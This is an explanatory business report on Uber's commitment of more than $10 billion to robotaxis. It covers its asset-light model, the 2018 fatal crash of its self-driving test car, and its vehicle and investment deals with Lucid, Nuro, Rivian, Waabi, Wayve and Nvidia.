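# Uber's plan to invest over $10 billion in robotaxis

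## What was Uber's business before it started paying for robotaxis?

Uber Technologies is a San Francisco company whose app lets people order rides, meals and groceries. It began in 2009 as Ubercab, dropped that name in 2011, and has traded on the New York Stock Exchange since May 2019. Rides account for about half of what customers spend through Uber, and deliveries for nearly all the rest. A small freight business matches companies that have goods to ship with hauliers. In August 2026, Uber's managers told investors in its *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) that they expected to commit more than $10 billion to robotaxis over the coming years. A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers while software does the driving, with or without a person on board who can take over. Until recently, Uber had mostly left drivers to buy their own cars.

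In the third quarter of 2026, customers spent $59.8 billion through Uber on 4.1 billion trips, including deliveries, and 215 million people used it in a typical month, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026).

### One ride, from request to payout

A rider types a destination into the app, and Uber's software estimates demand in the area, sets the fare she sees and looks for a nearby driver to offer the trip to. The driver accepts, picks her up and drops her off, and the app charges her card.

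The driver owns or leases the car. Uber's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to US regulators, describes American ride-hailing rules as written for apps that connect "individual drivers with their own vehicles" to passengers. The driver also pays for fuel, tyres and repairs and bears the loss in value as the car ages, and Uber reimburses none of this. In the United States, personal insurance does not cover work on a ride app, and every state requires commercial cover. Uber therefore arranges that cover itself and takes the cost out of the fare, as it tells drivers in *Service Fee, explained*.

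Suppose a rider pays a $30 fare and a $4 tip. These figures are invented, but the proportions are not far from Uber's averages. The driver gets $19 of the fare and the whole tip. Taxes and tolls take $2 of the fare, and insurance and card processing take another $4. Uber keeps the remaining $5, which it calls its service fee. Because Uber calculates the fee by subtracting everyone else's share, it varies from trip to trip. It can fall below zero when a driver has earned large bonuses, and Uber then loses money on that driver's work.

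The whole $30 counts towards Uber's gross bookings, the total that customers pay before drivers, couriers and merchants get their share. This total includes taxes and tolls but not tips. Because Uber passes on so much of this money, gross bookings are a good measure of how busy the app is but a poor measure of what the company earns.

Analysts look at Uber's take rate, the share of a fare that it keeps. On a $30 fare, for example, that share could be $5 or $9, depending on whether one counts the $4 that Uber collects and then pays out for insurance and processing. In 2025, Uber's revenue from rides was $29.7 billion on ride bookings of $97.5 billion, a take rate of about 30 per cent, or $9 on a $30 fare. The company prefers to subtract insurance and incentives, which it says puts its US take rate below 20 per cent, according to the Financial Times' *Uber commits $10bn to robotaxis in strategy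 shift*.

Uber's reported take rate, or revenue share, also depends on accounting. In some countries, Uber counts the entire fare as revenue and treats the driver's pay as a cost. A change to its British business removed driver pay from revenue there, which alone lowered the reported take rate for rides worldwide by about four percentage points in the second quarter of 2026. Uber reported no effect on the underlying economics, so comparing take rates across years can be misleading.

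The driver also has to pay for the car out of the $19. An older study by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, estimated that Uber's fees took about a third of what passengers paid, and that drivers averaged $11.77 an hour after those fees and the costs of their vehicles. Workers in service jobs, the lowest-paid major occupation in the comparison, averaged $14.99.

People call Uber "asset-light" because it earns fees from transactions and does not own the equipment that provides the service. In 2025 it had revenue of $52.0 billion and spent $336 million on property and equipment, about 65 cents for every $100 of revenue. It had roughly 34,000 employees at the end of that year. By the second quarter of 2026, 10.2 million drivers and couriers were earning money through the app. Uber treats them as independent contractors in most places, but courts and governments in several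 countries are contesting that status.

Because drivers supply their own cars, Uber pays nothing for the cars that sit idle when demand is low. Demand for rides rises and falls through the day, and so does the number of drivers on the road. More of them work on a busy Friday night than in the quiet hours of a Tuesday. To grow in a city, Uber needs to sign up more drivers, and it has often spent heavily on bonuses to keep them.

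### What a robotaxi changes

Besides driving, an Uber driver supplies the car, keeps it fuelled and clean, gets it repaired and finds somewhere to park it overnight. Without a driver, somebody else has to do each of these jobs.

Robotaxis are autonomous vehicles (AVs), which can drive themselves within set areas and conditions, such as the streets of one part of a city. Engineers call this Level 4 automation. Some robotaxis still carry a safety operator who can take over from the software, while others carry only passengers.

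A robotaxi service involves four roles. An AV developer makes the driving software. Examples are Nuro, Wayve and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. A carmaker such as Lucid or Rivian builds the vehicle. A fleet operator charges, cleans, repairs and stores it. A ride-hailing app finds the passengers, sets the price and sends the car. Any of these companies, or an outside investor, could own the car.

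One company can fill several of these roles. Tesla makes its own cars and driving software and runs its own app. Waymo runs its own app in San Francisco but works with Uber in Austin and Atlanta. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also partners with Uber, but its chief technology officer told the Financial Times that Zoox would operate its own app in every market where its vehicles run.

Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, has argued that a robotaxi business needs more than good software. Constellation Research's *Uber outlines its autonomous vehicle plan* reproduces his list of requirements: a safety record well beyond that of human drivers, regulations that allow the service, affordable hardware that factories can make in volume, good operations on the ground, and a network that keeps the cars busy. The network matters for utilisation, the share of a vehicle's available time spent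 on paid trips. He pointed out that even the cheapest fleet will struggle to bring in revenue if the cars stand idle. His point is reasonable, but it also suits Uber, whose main strength is its network of paying customers. The company had not always been content to provide only that network.

### Uber's own self-driving car

From 2015 to 2020, Uber tried to build its own autonomous driver. According to the car-industry analysts at S&P Global Mobility, it hired leading robotics experts into a unit called the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) to develop a system that would replace human drivers and cut costs. Replacing drivers was attractive because the driver's $19 is by far the largest part of the $30 ride.

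Shortly before ten at night on 18 March 2018, one of ATG's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, a suburb of Phoenix. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own driving system. The software was in control, with a woman in the driver's seat. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Herzberg's death was the first in the country involving a self-driving vehicle, Insurance Journal (2019) reported.

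The car's sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, but the software classed her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. It determined that emergency braking was needed only 1.3 seconds before impact, and the car's automatic braking system was off, as Fortune (2018) reported from the NTSB's preliminary findings. The NTSB also reported that Herzberg wore dark clothing and did not look towards the car until just before it hit her, according to METRO Magazine's *NTSB releases preliminary report on fatal Uber self-driving car crash* (2018).

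Later documents from the investigation were more critical of Uber. Its system could not predict what a jaywalking pedestrian would do, and its engineers had not designed the car to brake hard to lessen a crash it could no longer avoid. The board also criticized how people ran the unit, a problem that better software would not have fixed. In November 2019 it concluded that an "inadequate safety culture" at ATG had contributed to the death, as Roads & Bridges' *NTSB determines probable cause of Uber automated test vehicle crash in Arizona* (2019) reported.

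Uber closed its testing programme in Arizona after the crash but kept ATG, and investors still backed it. In 2019 Toyota and the car-parts maker Denso together put in $667 million, and SoftBank's Vision Fund added $333 million. The deal valued the unit at $7.25 billion, according to *Debevoise Advises Toyota as an Investor in Uber’s Advanced Technologies Group* (2020), an announcement from Toyota's lawyers, Debevoise & Plimpton.

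In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell ATG, its self-driving unit, to Aurora Innovation, a younger self-driving company. S&P Global Mobility attributes the change of course to heavy losses, the fatal accident and the closer scrutiny that followed. The Financial Times calls the sale a $4 billion deal and links it to Uber's new focus on profit.

Uber gave Aurora its self-driving unit, ATG, and $400 million in cash in return for 26 per cent of Aurora's shares. Tech Brew's *Uber Offloads Self-Driving and Flying Taxi Units* (2020) put the value of ATG in the deal at about $4 billion, 45 per cent less than the year before. That was the value of the Aurora shares exchanged in the deal, not cash that Uber received. Chapman and Hull (2020), in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*, reported that the deal valued Aurora at $10 billion, and that Uber's stake together with those of ATG's employees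 and outside investors came to 40 per cent, or $4 billion. Uber's own stake was worth $2.6 billion on paper.

Khosrowshahi joined Aurora's board, so Uber kept an interest in the technology without having to pay all the engineers. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, said that its first product would be in trucking and freight, according to Transport Topics (2020), so Uber's interest was not initially in robotaxis. Uber recorded a paper gain of $629 million on its Aurora shares in 2024 and a paper loss of $802 million in 2025.

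### Other companies' robotaxis

After selling ATG, Uber began offering rides in other companies' robotaxis through its app. In May 2023 Waymo announced a multiyear partnership in which a set number of its vehicles would carry Uber customers in Phoenix. The service opened that October in the Phoenix area, where ATG's car had killed Elaine Herzberg five and a half years earlier.

Waymo supplied the cars and their self-driving software, and Uber matched them with passengers. Little changed for riders. Someone who ordered an UberX or one of three other standard types of ride might be matched with a Waymo, and could then choose whether to confirm it. According to Waymo (2023), the cars were fully electric, had no human behind the wheel and operated across more than 225 square miles.

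Uber made similar agreements with other developers. By 2026 it had more than 25 partners across robotaxis, delivery and freight, according to S&P Global Mobility, and those partners bore the large costs and risks of developing the technology. On paper, this was the same as Uber's business with human drivers, in which it supplied the customers and someone else supplied the car.

### Thirty billion dollars of losses

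Uber owned few cars but was still expensive to run. It accumulated more than $30 billion in operating losses before it became profitable in 2023, according to the Financial Times. ATG accounts for some of that, but Uber also competed for both drivers and riders. It acknowledges in its annual report that, to stay competitive, it lowered fares and fees and offered large incentives to drivers and discounts to riders.

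Uber lost $1.8 billion on its operations in 2022 and made $1.1 billion in 2023, its first full year of operating profit, according to City A.M.'s *Uber reports first ever full-year operating profit*. The 2023 profit was less than one cent per dollar of that year's $137.9 billion in gross bookings. When Uber announced a plan in February 2024 to buy back up to $7 billion of its own shares, the stock rose by as much as 11 per cent in a day, according to Fortune (2024). By 2025 operating profit had reached $5.6 billion, or nearly three cents per dollar of bookings, which would be about 86 cents on the $30 ride.

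Uber's operations brought in $10.1 billion in cash in 2025, and its asset-light model let it keep nearly all of it. After spending $336 million on property and equipment, Uber had $9.8 billion in free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending. It spent $6.5 billion buying back its own shares that year. A taxi company with its own fleet would have had to spend much more of that cash replacing worn-out cars.

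Many shareholders invested in Uber for its profits. Walter Piecyk, an analyst at LightShed Partners, told the Financial Times that Uber has to reinvest for growth without losing the investors who arrived after it became profitable. Uber now expects to commit more money to robotaxis over several years than it generated in free cash flow in all of 2025.

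## What did the Financial Times report, and what has Uber confirmed?

On 15 April 2026 the Financial Times reported that Uber had committed more than $10 billion to robotaxis. The newspaper added up the deals Uber had announced over the previous year with more than a dozen robotaxi providers. It counted more than $7.5 billion for thousands of cars and more than $2.5 billion for shares in the companies behind the technology, all "in the next few years".

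The newspaper calculated these figures itself, using analysts' estimates and what people familiar with the deals told its reporters. The day before the report came out, the carmaker Lucid announced that Uber would invest a total of $500 million in the company and buy at least 35,000 of its cars. To value that order, the Financial Times had to estimate the price of the cars. It thought they would probably cost Uber at least $2 billion, or about $57,000 each. In August, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told analysts on Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that the car could cost $70,000 to $80,000. At that price, the same order would cost between $2.5 billion and $2.8 billion.

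The Financial Times also reported that Uber has to go ahead with the agreements only if its partners reach certain deployment milestones. This condition is easy to miss because the headline uses the word "commits" for the $10 billion. The article's text more cautiously describes Uber as "on track" to invest and spend these amounts.

Other news organizations repeated the figures but could not check them. Reuters wrote that it could not immediately verify the report and that Uber had not immediately responded to its questions, in a story The Business Standard ran as *Uber commits $10 billion to robotaxis in strategy shift*. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, also got no reply before publishing. This is common on the day of a scoop and is no reason to doubt the story, but in April the Financial Times was the only source for the total. Smart Cities Dive described the $7.5 billion for vehicles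 as committed and only the $2.5 billion for stakes as "potentially" on its way, a distinction the Financial Times did not make when it mentioned the milestones.

### What counts as a commitment

The word "commit" can cover money Uber has already paid, money it now owes, and money it will owe only if a partner does what it promised.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that Uber pays a developer $100 million for shares when they sign a deal. Uber also agrees to buy another $200 million of shares once the developer's cars carry passengers without a safety operator, and 10,000 cars at $60,000 each, or $600 million in total, once the service is running in five cities. A journalist could fairly call this a $900 million commitment, but at signing Uber has spent only $100 million and owes nothing more. If the developer manages to do without safety operators but then runs out of money in its third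 city, Uber owes the $200 million but never has to buy the cars.

Neither the Financial Times in April nor Uber in August divided the $10 billion this way, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it Uber could still avoid paying. Uber's accounts show that it had not already bought the fleets when the story appeared, since its total spending on property and equipment in 2025 was less than a twentieth of the $7.5 billion.

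Another difference between shares and cars is that a car loses value with every mile, while a stake in a developer can rise in value or become worthless. Uber may also be able to sell the stake. Uber reported that changes in the value of all its shareholdings, not only those in robotaxi companies, added a net $1.6 billion to its profit before tax in the second quarter of 2026.

### Uber's own total

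In prepared remarks released with Uber's second-quarter results on 5 August 2026, Khosrowshahi wrote that the company expected to commit "over $10 billion of capital over the coming years". He listed equity investments, infrastructure and "vehicle offtake commitments", which are promises to take a producer's output. Such a promise can make a carmaker more confident that its cars will sell before it pays to set up a production line.

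On the call with analysts that day, Justin Post of Bank of America asked how the $10 billion would affect Uber's profits. Finance chief Balaji Krishnamurthy replied that the investment would run over several years and that investors had already seen Uber announce most of it with its partners over the past year or so, according to Uber's transcript. So the August figure largely covers the same deals that the Financial Times added up in April.

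Krishnamurthy split the investments into two kinds. Uber buys shares in the companies that write the driving software, usually with clear milestones attached. It also uses its own finances to help get robotaxis running, which can mean supporting fleet operations, paying for property, or giving carmakers the purchase commitments they need. He did not give an amount for either. In response to Post's question about profits, he said there would be an effect as the cars came closer to deployment, and that Uber would tell investors its size then.

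Uber therefore confirmed the rough total and the kinds of spending it would cover, but not the split between $2.5 billion and $7.5 billion. Its list also includes infrastructure, which the Financial Times did not list separately. Yildirim (2026), in *‘They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues’*, an article for the technology site Gizmodo, connects the infrastructure spending with charging stations, on which Uber had earlier said it would spend more than $100 million, or about one per cent of the total. Depots could cost much more. Uber's AV Labs unit is also sending out hundreds of cars fitted with sensors to collect driving data for its partners. Uber calls this work part of its "data and infrastructure layer", so the $10 billion may include it as well.

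The Financial Times' figures and Uber's are all minimums, so the difference between them doesn't show how much Uber will spend on infrastructure. If Uber spent $1 billion on depots, for example, the full total could be $11 billion, or the newspaper could have overestimated the cost of the fleets.

Khosrowshahi mentioned the total again in a remark that the Chinese car-news site Sina Auto published on 4 November as a headline with no article beneath it. 新浪汽车's *优步CEO达拉·科斯罗萨西表示，我们已承诺未来在自动驾驶汽车领域投入约100亿美元。* (2026) translates roughly as "Uber's chief executive says we have committed to invest about $10 billion in autonomous vehicles in the future." In August Uber "expected to commit" the money, but in the headline it has already done so, and the amount has changed from "over" to "about" $10 billion. Uber may have signed more binding agreements in those three months, but one translated sentence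 is weak evidence for that. Khosrowshahi may have been speaking loosely, or the translator may have simplified his wording. The headline does suggest that the total had not changed much since the summer.

| Account | What it counts | Over what period | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, 15 April 2026 | More than $2.5 billion for stakes and more than $7.5 billion for fleets | "The next few years" | Committed, but dependent on deployment milestones |
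| Uber, written remarks, 5 August 2026 | Over $10 billion for stakes, infrastructure and vehicle commitments | "The coming years" | Uber expects to commit it |
| Uber, finance chief, 5 August 2026 | The same $10 billion, with no sums for its parts | Several years | Mostly announced already; stakes usually have milestones |
| Sina Auto (新浪汽车), 4 November 2026 | About $10 billion for autonomous vehicles | The future | Uber has committed it |

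None of these accounts gives a final year for the spending, so the burden on Uber is hard to judge. Spread evenly over three years, $10 billion would be about $3.3 billion a year, roughly half of what Uber spent on share buybacks in 2025. Over six years, it would be about $1.7 billion a year. The spending is unlikely to be even, since the large car orders come due only as the technology is shown to work.

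### The 120,000 vehicles

In the same August remarks, Khosrowshahi wrote that partners had "committed approximately 120,000 vehicles to the Uber network over the coming years". Some journalists linked this number to the $10 billion. For example, TechSpot's *Uber is spending $10 billion to deploy 120,000 robotaxis across 15 cities* (2026) says the money is for deploying those vehicles.

Uber expects to commit the $10 billion, and part of it will buy shares and infrastructure. Its partners have promised to make the 120,000 vehicles available through its app, and a partner can supply cars that Uber never pays for, as Waymo did in Phoenix. Uber did not say that the $10 billion would buy the 120,000 vehicles.

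The 15 cities do not belong in the headline either, because Uber was aiming to offer robotaxis in as many as 15 cities by the end of 2026, whereas the 120,000 vehicles are due over several years. Those first cities will have far fewer cars. According to the TechSpot article itself, London's transport authority had cleared 15 cars from the developer Wayve, each with a safety operator.

The prices also make the headline doubtful. If all 120,000 vehicles cost as much as Khosrowshahi's figure for the Lucid, the bill would be $8.4 billion to $9.6 billion. That would leave at most $1.6 billion of the $10 billion for everything else, and the Financial Times counted more than $2.5 billion for stakes alone. But other models may be cheaper than the Lucid, and Uber's total has no stated upper limit, so these figures don't establish who is paying.

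TechSpot was right that the money and the 120,000 vehicles are connected, but wrong to treat the money as the vehicles' price. When Krishnamurthy described how Uber would use its finances to support depots and carmakers, he brought up the 120,000 vehicles himself and said that "a lot of that" would be an example, according to Uber's transcript. So Uber's money does support many of these vehicles in some form. Depending on the car, that might mean buying it, promising the carmaker a sale, or paying for the place where it charges overnight. Uber also said it was looking for outside investors to share the cost.

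Yildirim made a smaller change to the same announcement, writing that Uber's executives were "ready to spend" $10 billion. The article then quotes Khosrowshahi, who says only that Uber expects to commit the money.

### Why Uber says it needs to commit the money

Khosrowshahi explained the purpose of the deals to investors in February 2026, two months before anyone put a total on them. "We are putting our capital up in order to guarantee supply" of robotaxis, he said, in remarks the Financial Times later quoted. He added that much of it would be on profitable terms and that Uber would keep making such commitments.

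Uber has never needed to order cars years in advance because its human drivers bring their own. For robotaxis, a carmaker first has to design a vehicle that can take the sensors and computers, then build it in large numbers, and it has little reason to do so until somebody promises to buy. In February, Khosrowshahi also urged carmakers to start expanding their capacity and said that Uber intended to carry the largest share of the world's robotaxi trips by 2029, Smart Cities Dive reported. To reach that goal, Uber needs carmakers to build enough robotaxis and needs those cars to be available through its app.

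The shares serve the same purpose. Krishnamurthy said that Uber's stakes let it see what its partners plan to build and put it at the "front of the line" when they are ready to offer rides. He also said that for every dollar Uber had invested so far, its partners had raised another $2.50 from other investors, which he believes Uber's involvement helps to bring in. It probably does help, since a developer with a large customer is a safer investment than one without. But the ratio does not show how much the developers would have raised anyway. Nvidia, for instance, invested alongside Uber in Wayve and Waabi, but it makes chips for self-driving cars and so has its own reasons to want such companies to succeed.

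Uber also wants more than one supplier. When an analyst asked in August about press reports on its relationship with Waymo, Khosrowshahi called Waymo a very important partner and said he believed the two companies would still be working together in Austin and Atlanta in 2027. He added that Uber wanted to make sure it was "not dependent on one partner". One way to do that is to fund several younger developers so they can reach the market.

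The Financial Times described the motive less favourably, as an attempt to avoid disruption. Uber's shares had fallen by almost 23 per cent in the six months before the report, and the newspaper attributed the fall largely to investors' fear that a few robotaxi companies would replace Uber as the intermediary between drivers and passengers. This explanation is consistent with Khosrowshahi's, because a company that expected to have its choice of robotaxis would not need to pay in advance to secure them.

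Zach Greenberger, the chief executive of Nexar, which develops technology for autonomous vehicles, told Smart Cities Dive that Uber was giving up simple margins in return for "structural control" of the next decade of transport. "Structural control" seems too strong a term for agreements that depend on milestones. If a developer fails to deliver, Uber keeps the next payment but has no robotaxis to send to its customers. Investors were already worried about this in August, when Post asked whether Lucid could build the cars that Uber had ordered.

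## What has Uber promised to each carmaker and software developer?

Lucid, an electric carmaker, has Uber's largest known vehicle order. Uber has invested $500 million in Lucid, and Uber and its fleet operators are under contract to buy at least 35,000 of its cars. Uber has also invested in the carmaker Rivian and the software developers Nuro, Wayve and Waabi, but the terms vary widely. Waabi, for example, has only a planned number of cars, and it had no carmaker to build them when the Financial Times reported on it in April.

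### Lucid's two contracts

Uber and Lucid signed their first contract on 16 July 2025. In a filing with US regulators, Lucid (2025) reported that Uber and "its designated fleet operators" had agreed to buy at least 20,000 Gravity SUVs, modified to drive themselves with Nuro's software. They have six years to do so from the start of production, which Lucid planned for late 2026. Uber also agreed to invest $300 million in Lucid. According to Capital Brief, this gave Uber a 5 per cent stake and made it Lucid's second-largest shareholder after Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF).

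The second contract, of 14 April 2026, covers at least 25,000 cars of a cheaper model called the Midsize. Lucid aims to start building the robotaxi version in late 2028, according to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Uber and its fleet operators again have six years to buy the cars, so the last may not arrive until late 2034.

The two minimums add up to 45,000 cars, but Uber is committed to only 35,000 because the first contract has an offset clause. The clause appears to let 10,000 Midsize cars count towards the Gravity order as well. If so, 25,000 Midsize cars and 10,000 Gravitys would meet both minimums. The April deal added 15,000 cars to the total but moved much of the order from the Gravity, which Lucid already makes, to the Midsize, which it has yet to launch.

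Uber's minimum order for the Midsize holds only if Lucid keeps making the ordinary Midsize, meets agreed quality thresholds and fills Uber's orders on time. For cars sold outside the United States, Lucid also needs the right permits. If too few private buyers want the ordinary version and Lucid stops making it, Uber's obligation could end too. Lucid later filed a one-page amendment to the contract, according to BamSEC, an index of company filings, so some details may have changed since April.

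With the second contract, Uber bought another $200 million of Lucid shares at $8.32 each. It cannot sell them before October 2027 without Lucid's consent. In August, Lucid (2026) registered these shares for resale, a legal step that prepares for a sale but does not mean Uber has sold any. Electrek (2026) reported from a regulatory filing that Uber owned 37.8 million shares, or 11.5 per cent of the company, after the April purchase.

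According to BamSEC, Lucid's share price had fallen to $4.16 by 6 October 2026, half of what Uber paid in April. If Uber still held all its shares, they were worth about $157 million, less than a third of the $500 million it had invested.

In return, Uber gets cars that rival apps cannot offer. The partners described the Gravity programme as "created exclusively for the Uber ride-hailing platform" (Lucid, 2025). The Midsize should also make each ride cheaper to provide. Lucid (2026) plans to sell the ordinary version from under $50,000, and Khosrowshahi said in the same announcement that the model offered a clearer path to "stronger unit economics" (more profit from each car).

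The change of model also helps to explain why estimates of the order's cost differ so much. In 2025 the Financial Times valued the first 20,000 cars at roughly $2 billion with Nuro's sensors, according to Capital Brief, or about $100,000 each. In April 2026 it said 35,000 cars were worth "at least" $2 billion. These estimates are compatible if most of the cars are Midsizes. Ten thousand Gravitys at $100,000 would cost $1 billion, and 25,000 Midsizes at $50,000 would cost another $1.25 billion. But $50,000 is the planned price of a Midsize without the self-driving equipment, so the total is likely to be higher. Khosrowshahi's August figure of $70,000 to $80,000 per car is probably a better estimate.

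### Nuro

Nuro's software drives the Lucid cars, so Uber's investment in Nuro adds no vehicles to the total. When the three companies announced their partnership in July 2025, they called this investment "significant" without giving a figure, and Uber took a seat on Nuro's board, Capital Brief reported. In June 2026, Reuters put the investment at close to $500 million.

Uber has put about $1 billion into the two companies behind a single robotaxi. If Lucid stopped making cars, Nuro would have to adapt its software to another vehicle. If Nuro's software fell short, Uber might be left with an order for cars that could not drive themselves well enough to carry passengers. The conditions Lucid listed for the Midsize order are mostly about the cars and their delivery, and none mentions Nuro's software. However, the deployment milestones the Financial Times mentioned may protect Uber in that case.

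### Rivian, step by step

Rivian makes electric pickups, SUVs and delivery vans in the United States. It signed a deal with Uber on 18 March 2026, and the companies announced it the next day. The headline numbers were $1.25 billion and 50,000 robotaxis, but both are maximums. The terms that Chapman (2026), in *Uber is betting $1.25 billion on Rivian to build a fleet*, reported for the Associated Press divide into four parts:

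- **First payment:** Uber committed $300 million at signing, subject to regulatory approval.
- **Later payments:** Uber will invest up to $950 million more by 2031 if Rivian's self-driving technology reaches certain milestones by set dates.
- **Initial order:** Uber or its fleet partners expect to buy 10,000 of Rivian's R2 SUVs, equipped to drive themselves.
- **Option:** Uber or its partners can buy up to 40,000 more in 2030 but do not have to.

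Suppose each car costs $60,000, a price invented for this example. If regulators approve the first payment but Rivian then misses its milestones and never delivers a working robotaxi, Uber will have spent $300 million and will own a stake in Rivian. If Rivian meets every milestone and delivers the first 10,000 cars, the investment and the cars will cost $1.85 billion in total. If Uber and its partners also exercise the full option, the total will rise to $4.25 billion.

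It is less clear what would happen if Rivian missed a milestone but could still supply the cars. The companies' contract may cover this, but the public version of Rivian's *Master Framework Agreement* (2026) omits some terms that Rivian treats as confidential.

The option is useful to Uber mainly because of its timing. Rivian's first robotaxis should start work in San Francisco and Miami in 2028, so Uber may have two years of results by 2030, before it decides on the other 40,000. Rivian can't count on selling those 40,000 cars when it plans its factories, although Uber might want them at short notice. The companies hope to be in 25 cities across the United States, Canada and Europe by 2031.

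Rivian also differs from Lucid in making both the car and the software that drives it. Khosrowshahi gave this as a reason for the investment. According to Uber's transcript, he told analysts in August that the robotaxi would have a "very affordable bill of materials", or cost of parts. With Rivian, Uber does not have to wait for two companies to fit their work together, as it does with Lucid and Nuro. But if Rivian's software is late, the deal includes no other developer that could take over.

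Rivian's shares rose 10 per cent before the market opened on the day of the announcement, Chapman reported, while Uber's rose less than 1 per cent. Investors evidently thought the deal was good for Rivian. The small rise in Uber's shares is weaker evidence of what they thought it meant for Uber, because Uber is much larger and $300 million matters less to it.

### Waabi, Wayve and Nvidia

Waabi's main business has been self-driving trucks, but it plans to equip 25,000 robotaxis for Uber. In April it still needed a carmaker, and Uber was helping it finalise a deal with one, according to the Financial Times. Uber also helped bring Nuro and Lucid together in 2025.

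Waabi's 25,000 cars match the minimum in Lucid's second contract, but the plans for them are less definite. Lucid's cars have a model name, a target date for production and buyers who must take them if Lucid meets its conditions, while Waabi's did not have a manufacturer in April. Any total for Uber's future fleet hides this difference by adding the two numbers together.

The London developer Wayve, which like Waabi is backed by Uber and Nvidia, fits its software to cars from more than one manufacturer. It uses the electric Ford Mustang Mach-E in London, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and is working with Nissan on a pilot in Tokyo. That should make it easier for Uber to find cars for Wayve's software, whereas Nuro's robotaxi depends on one carmaker, Lucid. So far the numbers of cars are small, such as 15 for London.

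Nvidia is more a supplier to Uber than an investment. It sells a set of computers and sensors called Hyperion, which carmakers can build into their vehicles, along with software to run on it. PYMNTS's *Uber Looks to AI and Autonomous Vehicles to Drive Next-Gen Growth* reported that an initial 5,000 vehicles from Stellantis, the group that owns Jeep, Fiat and Peugeot, would use Hyperion. If several carmakers adopt the same equipment, Uber will have more of them to choose from. Uber can also offer Nvidia driving data as well as money. The two companies plan to gather more than 3 million hours of it to train and test self-driving software, according to S&P Global Mobility.

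Uber expects cars with Nvidia's technology to start in Los Angeles and San Francisco in 2027 and to reach 28 cities by 2028. Five thousand cars would average fewer than 180 per city, so a sizable service would need more vehicles from Stellantis or other carmakers.

### Other partners

The known terms for most of Uber's other robotaxi partners are mainly places and dates. Avride supplies robotaxis in Dallas, and WeRide supplies them in Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Riyadh. Baidu plans to join Uber in London. Pony.ai is working with Verne on a service in Zagreb, and Volkswagen has planned to bring its electric ID. Buzz van to Uber in Los Angeles. These partners give Uber access to more cities, particularly outside the United States, and some of their cars are probably among the 120,000.

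Uber's investments in Lucid, Nuro and Rivian come to about $2.25 billion, if Rivian earns every payment. The Financial Times calculated a total of more than $2.5 billion for stakes in all of Uber's partners, which would leave at least $250 million for the others, presumably including Wayve and Waabi. This estimate is rough because the newspaper made its calculation two months before Reuters reported the figure for Nuro.

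The table sets out the main deals.

| Partner | Uber's investment | Vehicles | Buyer and main conditions | Dates | What Uber gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid | $500 million, for 11.5% of the shares in April 2026 | At least 35,000 | Uber and its fleet operators; for the Midsize, Lucid must meet quality, production and delivery terms | Gravity from late 2026, Midsize from late 2028, with six years to buy each | Cars built only for Uber's service, and shares |
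| Nuro | Close to $500 million | None beyond Lucid's | Supplies software for the Lucid cars | Partnership began in July 2025 | Driving software and a board seat |
| Rivian | $300 million at first, up to $1.25 billion by 2031 | 10,000, with an option on 40,000 more | Uber or its fleet partners; later payments depend on milestones | First cities in 2028, option in 2030 | A car and its software from one company, and a stake |
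| Waabi | Uber and Nvidia both invested | 25,000 planned | Needed a carmaker in April 2026 | Depends on a carmaker | Another supplier of driving software |
| Wayve | Uber and Nvidia both invested | Small numbers so far | Uses cars from Ford and Nissan | London and Tokyo planned for 2026 | Software that works in different makers' cars |
| Nvidia and Stellantis | Mainly a supply partnership | 5,000 at first | Buyer unclear | Two US launches in 2027, 28 cities by 2028 | Equipment that several carmakers can use |

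### Where the 120,000 vehicles come from

Uber has not said how many of the 120,000 vehicles each partner has committed, but the deals in the table allow a rough estimate. Lucid's 35,000, Rivian's first 10,000, Waabi's 25,000 and Stellantis's 5,000 add up to 75,000, leaving 45,000 unaccounted for. Rivian's option would supply up to 40,000 of those. If it were used in full, only about 5,000 would be left for Wayve, Baidu, WeRide and the other partners.

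The fit is close enough to suggest that Uber counted the option, though the other partners could instead have promised 45,000 cars between them. If Uber did, Khosrowshahi's wording was still defensible. He wrote that partners had committed the vehicles to Uber's network, and an option can oblige Rivian to supply cars if Uber asks for them, even though Uber doesn't have to ask.

The Financial Times' estimate of more than $7.5 billion for fleets also seems to include more than the known orders. Only Lucid's 35,000 cars and Rivian's first 10,000 in the table have a known buyer. If these 45,000 cars accounted for the whole $7.5 billion, each would cost about $167,000, more than twice the highest price Khosrowshahi gave for the Lucid. With Waabi, Stellantis and the Rivian option included, the same money would cover 115,000 cars at about $65,000 each, a much more believable price. Unless Uber has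 large unannounced orders, a good part of the $7.5 billion is probably for cars that nobody yet has to buy.

Fewer than two-fifths of the 120,000 vehicles have a known buyer, and even those orders depend on the carmakers. Many of the cars are also years away. Krishnamurthy told analysts that Uber was looking to deliver on the 120,000 "over the next few years", but Rivian's option falls in 2030 and Lucid's second contract could run until 2034.

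Uber's nearer-term target, announced in November, is more than 2,000 autonomous cars by 2027, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). That is less than 2 per cent of the 120,000. S&P Global Mobility had earlier reported that Uber intended to have 100,000 by 2027, which now looks far out of reach.

### Can Lucid deliver?

Lucid accounts for more than a quarter of the 120,000 vehicles and for most of those with a known buyer, so its troubles in 2026 matter a great deal to Uber. Its leadership was changing when it signed the second contract, in April. Marc Winterhoff, the interim chief executive, announced the deal five days after Lucid sent a job offer to Silvio Napoli, who then took over.

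In June, Lucid cut one of the two shifts at its Arizona factory. It built 2,954 cars in the third quarter, 38 per cent fewer than in the second, and delivered 3,806, according to *Lucid Production Plunges As The EV Maker Tries To Clear Inventory* (Dnistran, 2026). Lucid was building fewer cars than it sold to clear its stock. This saves cash, but a carmaker with strong demand would have little reason to do it.

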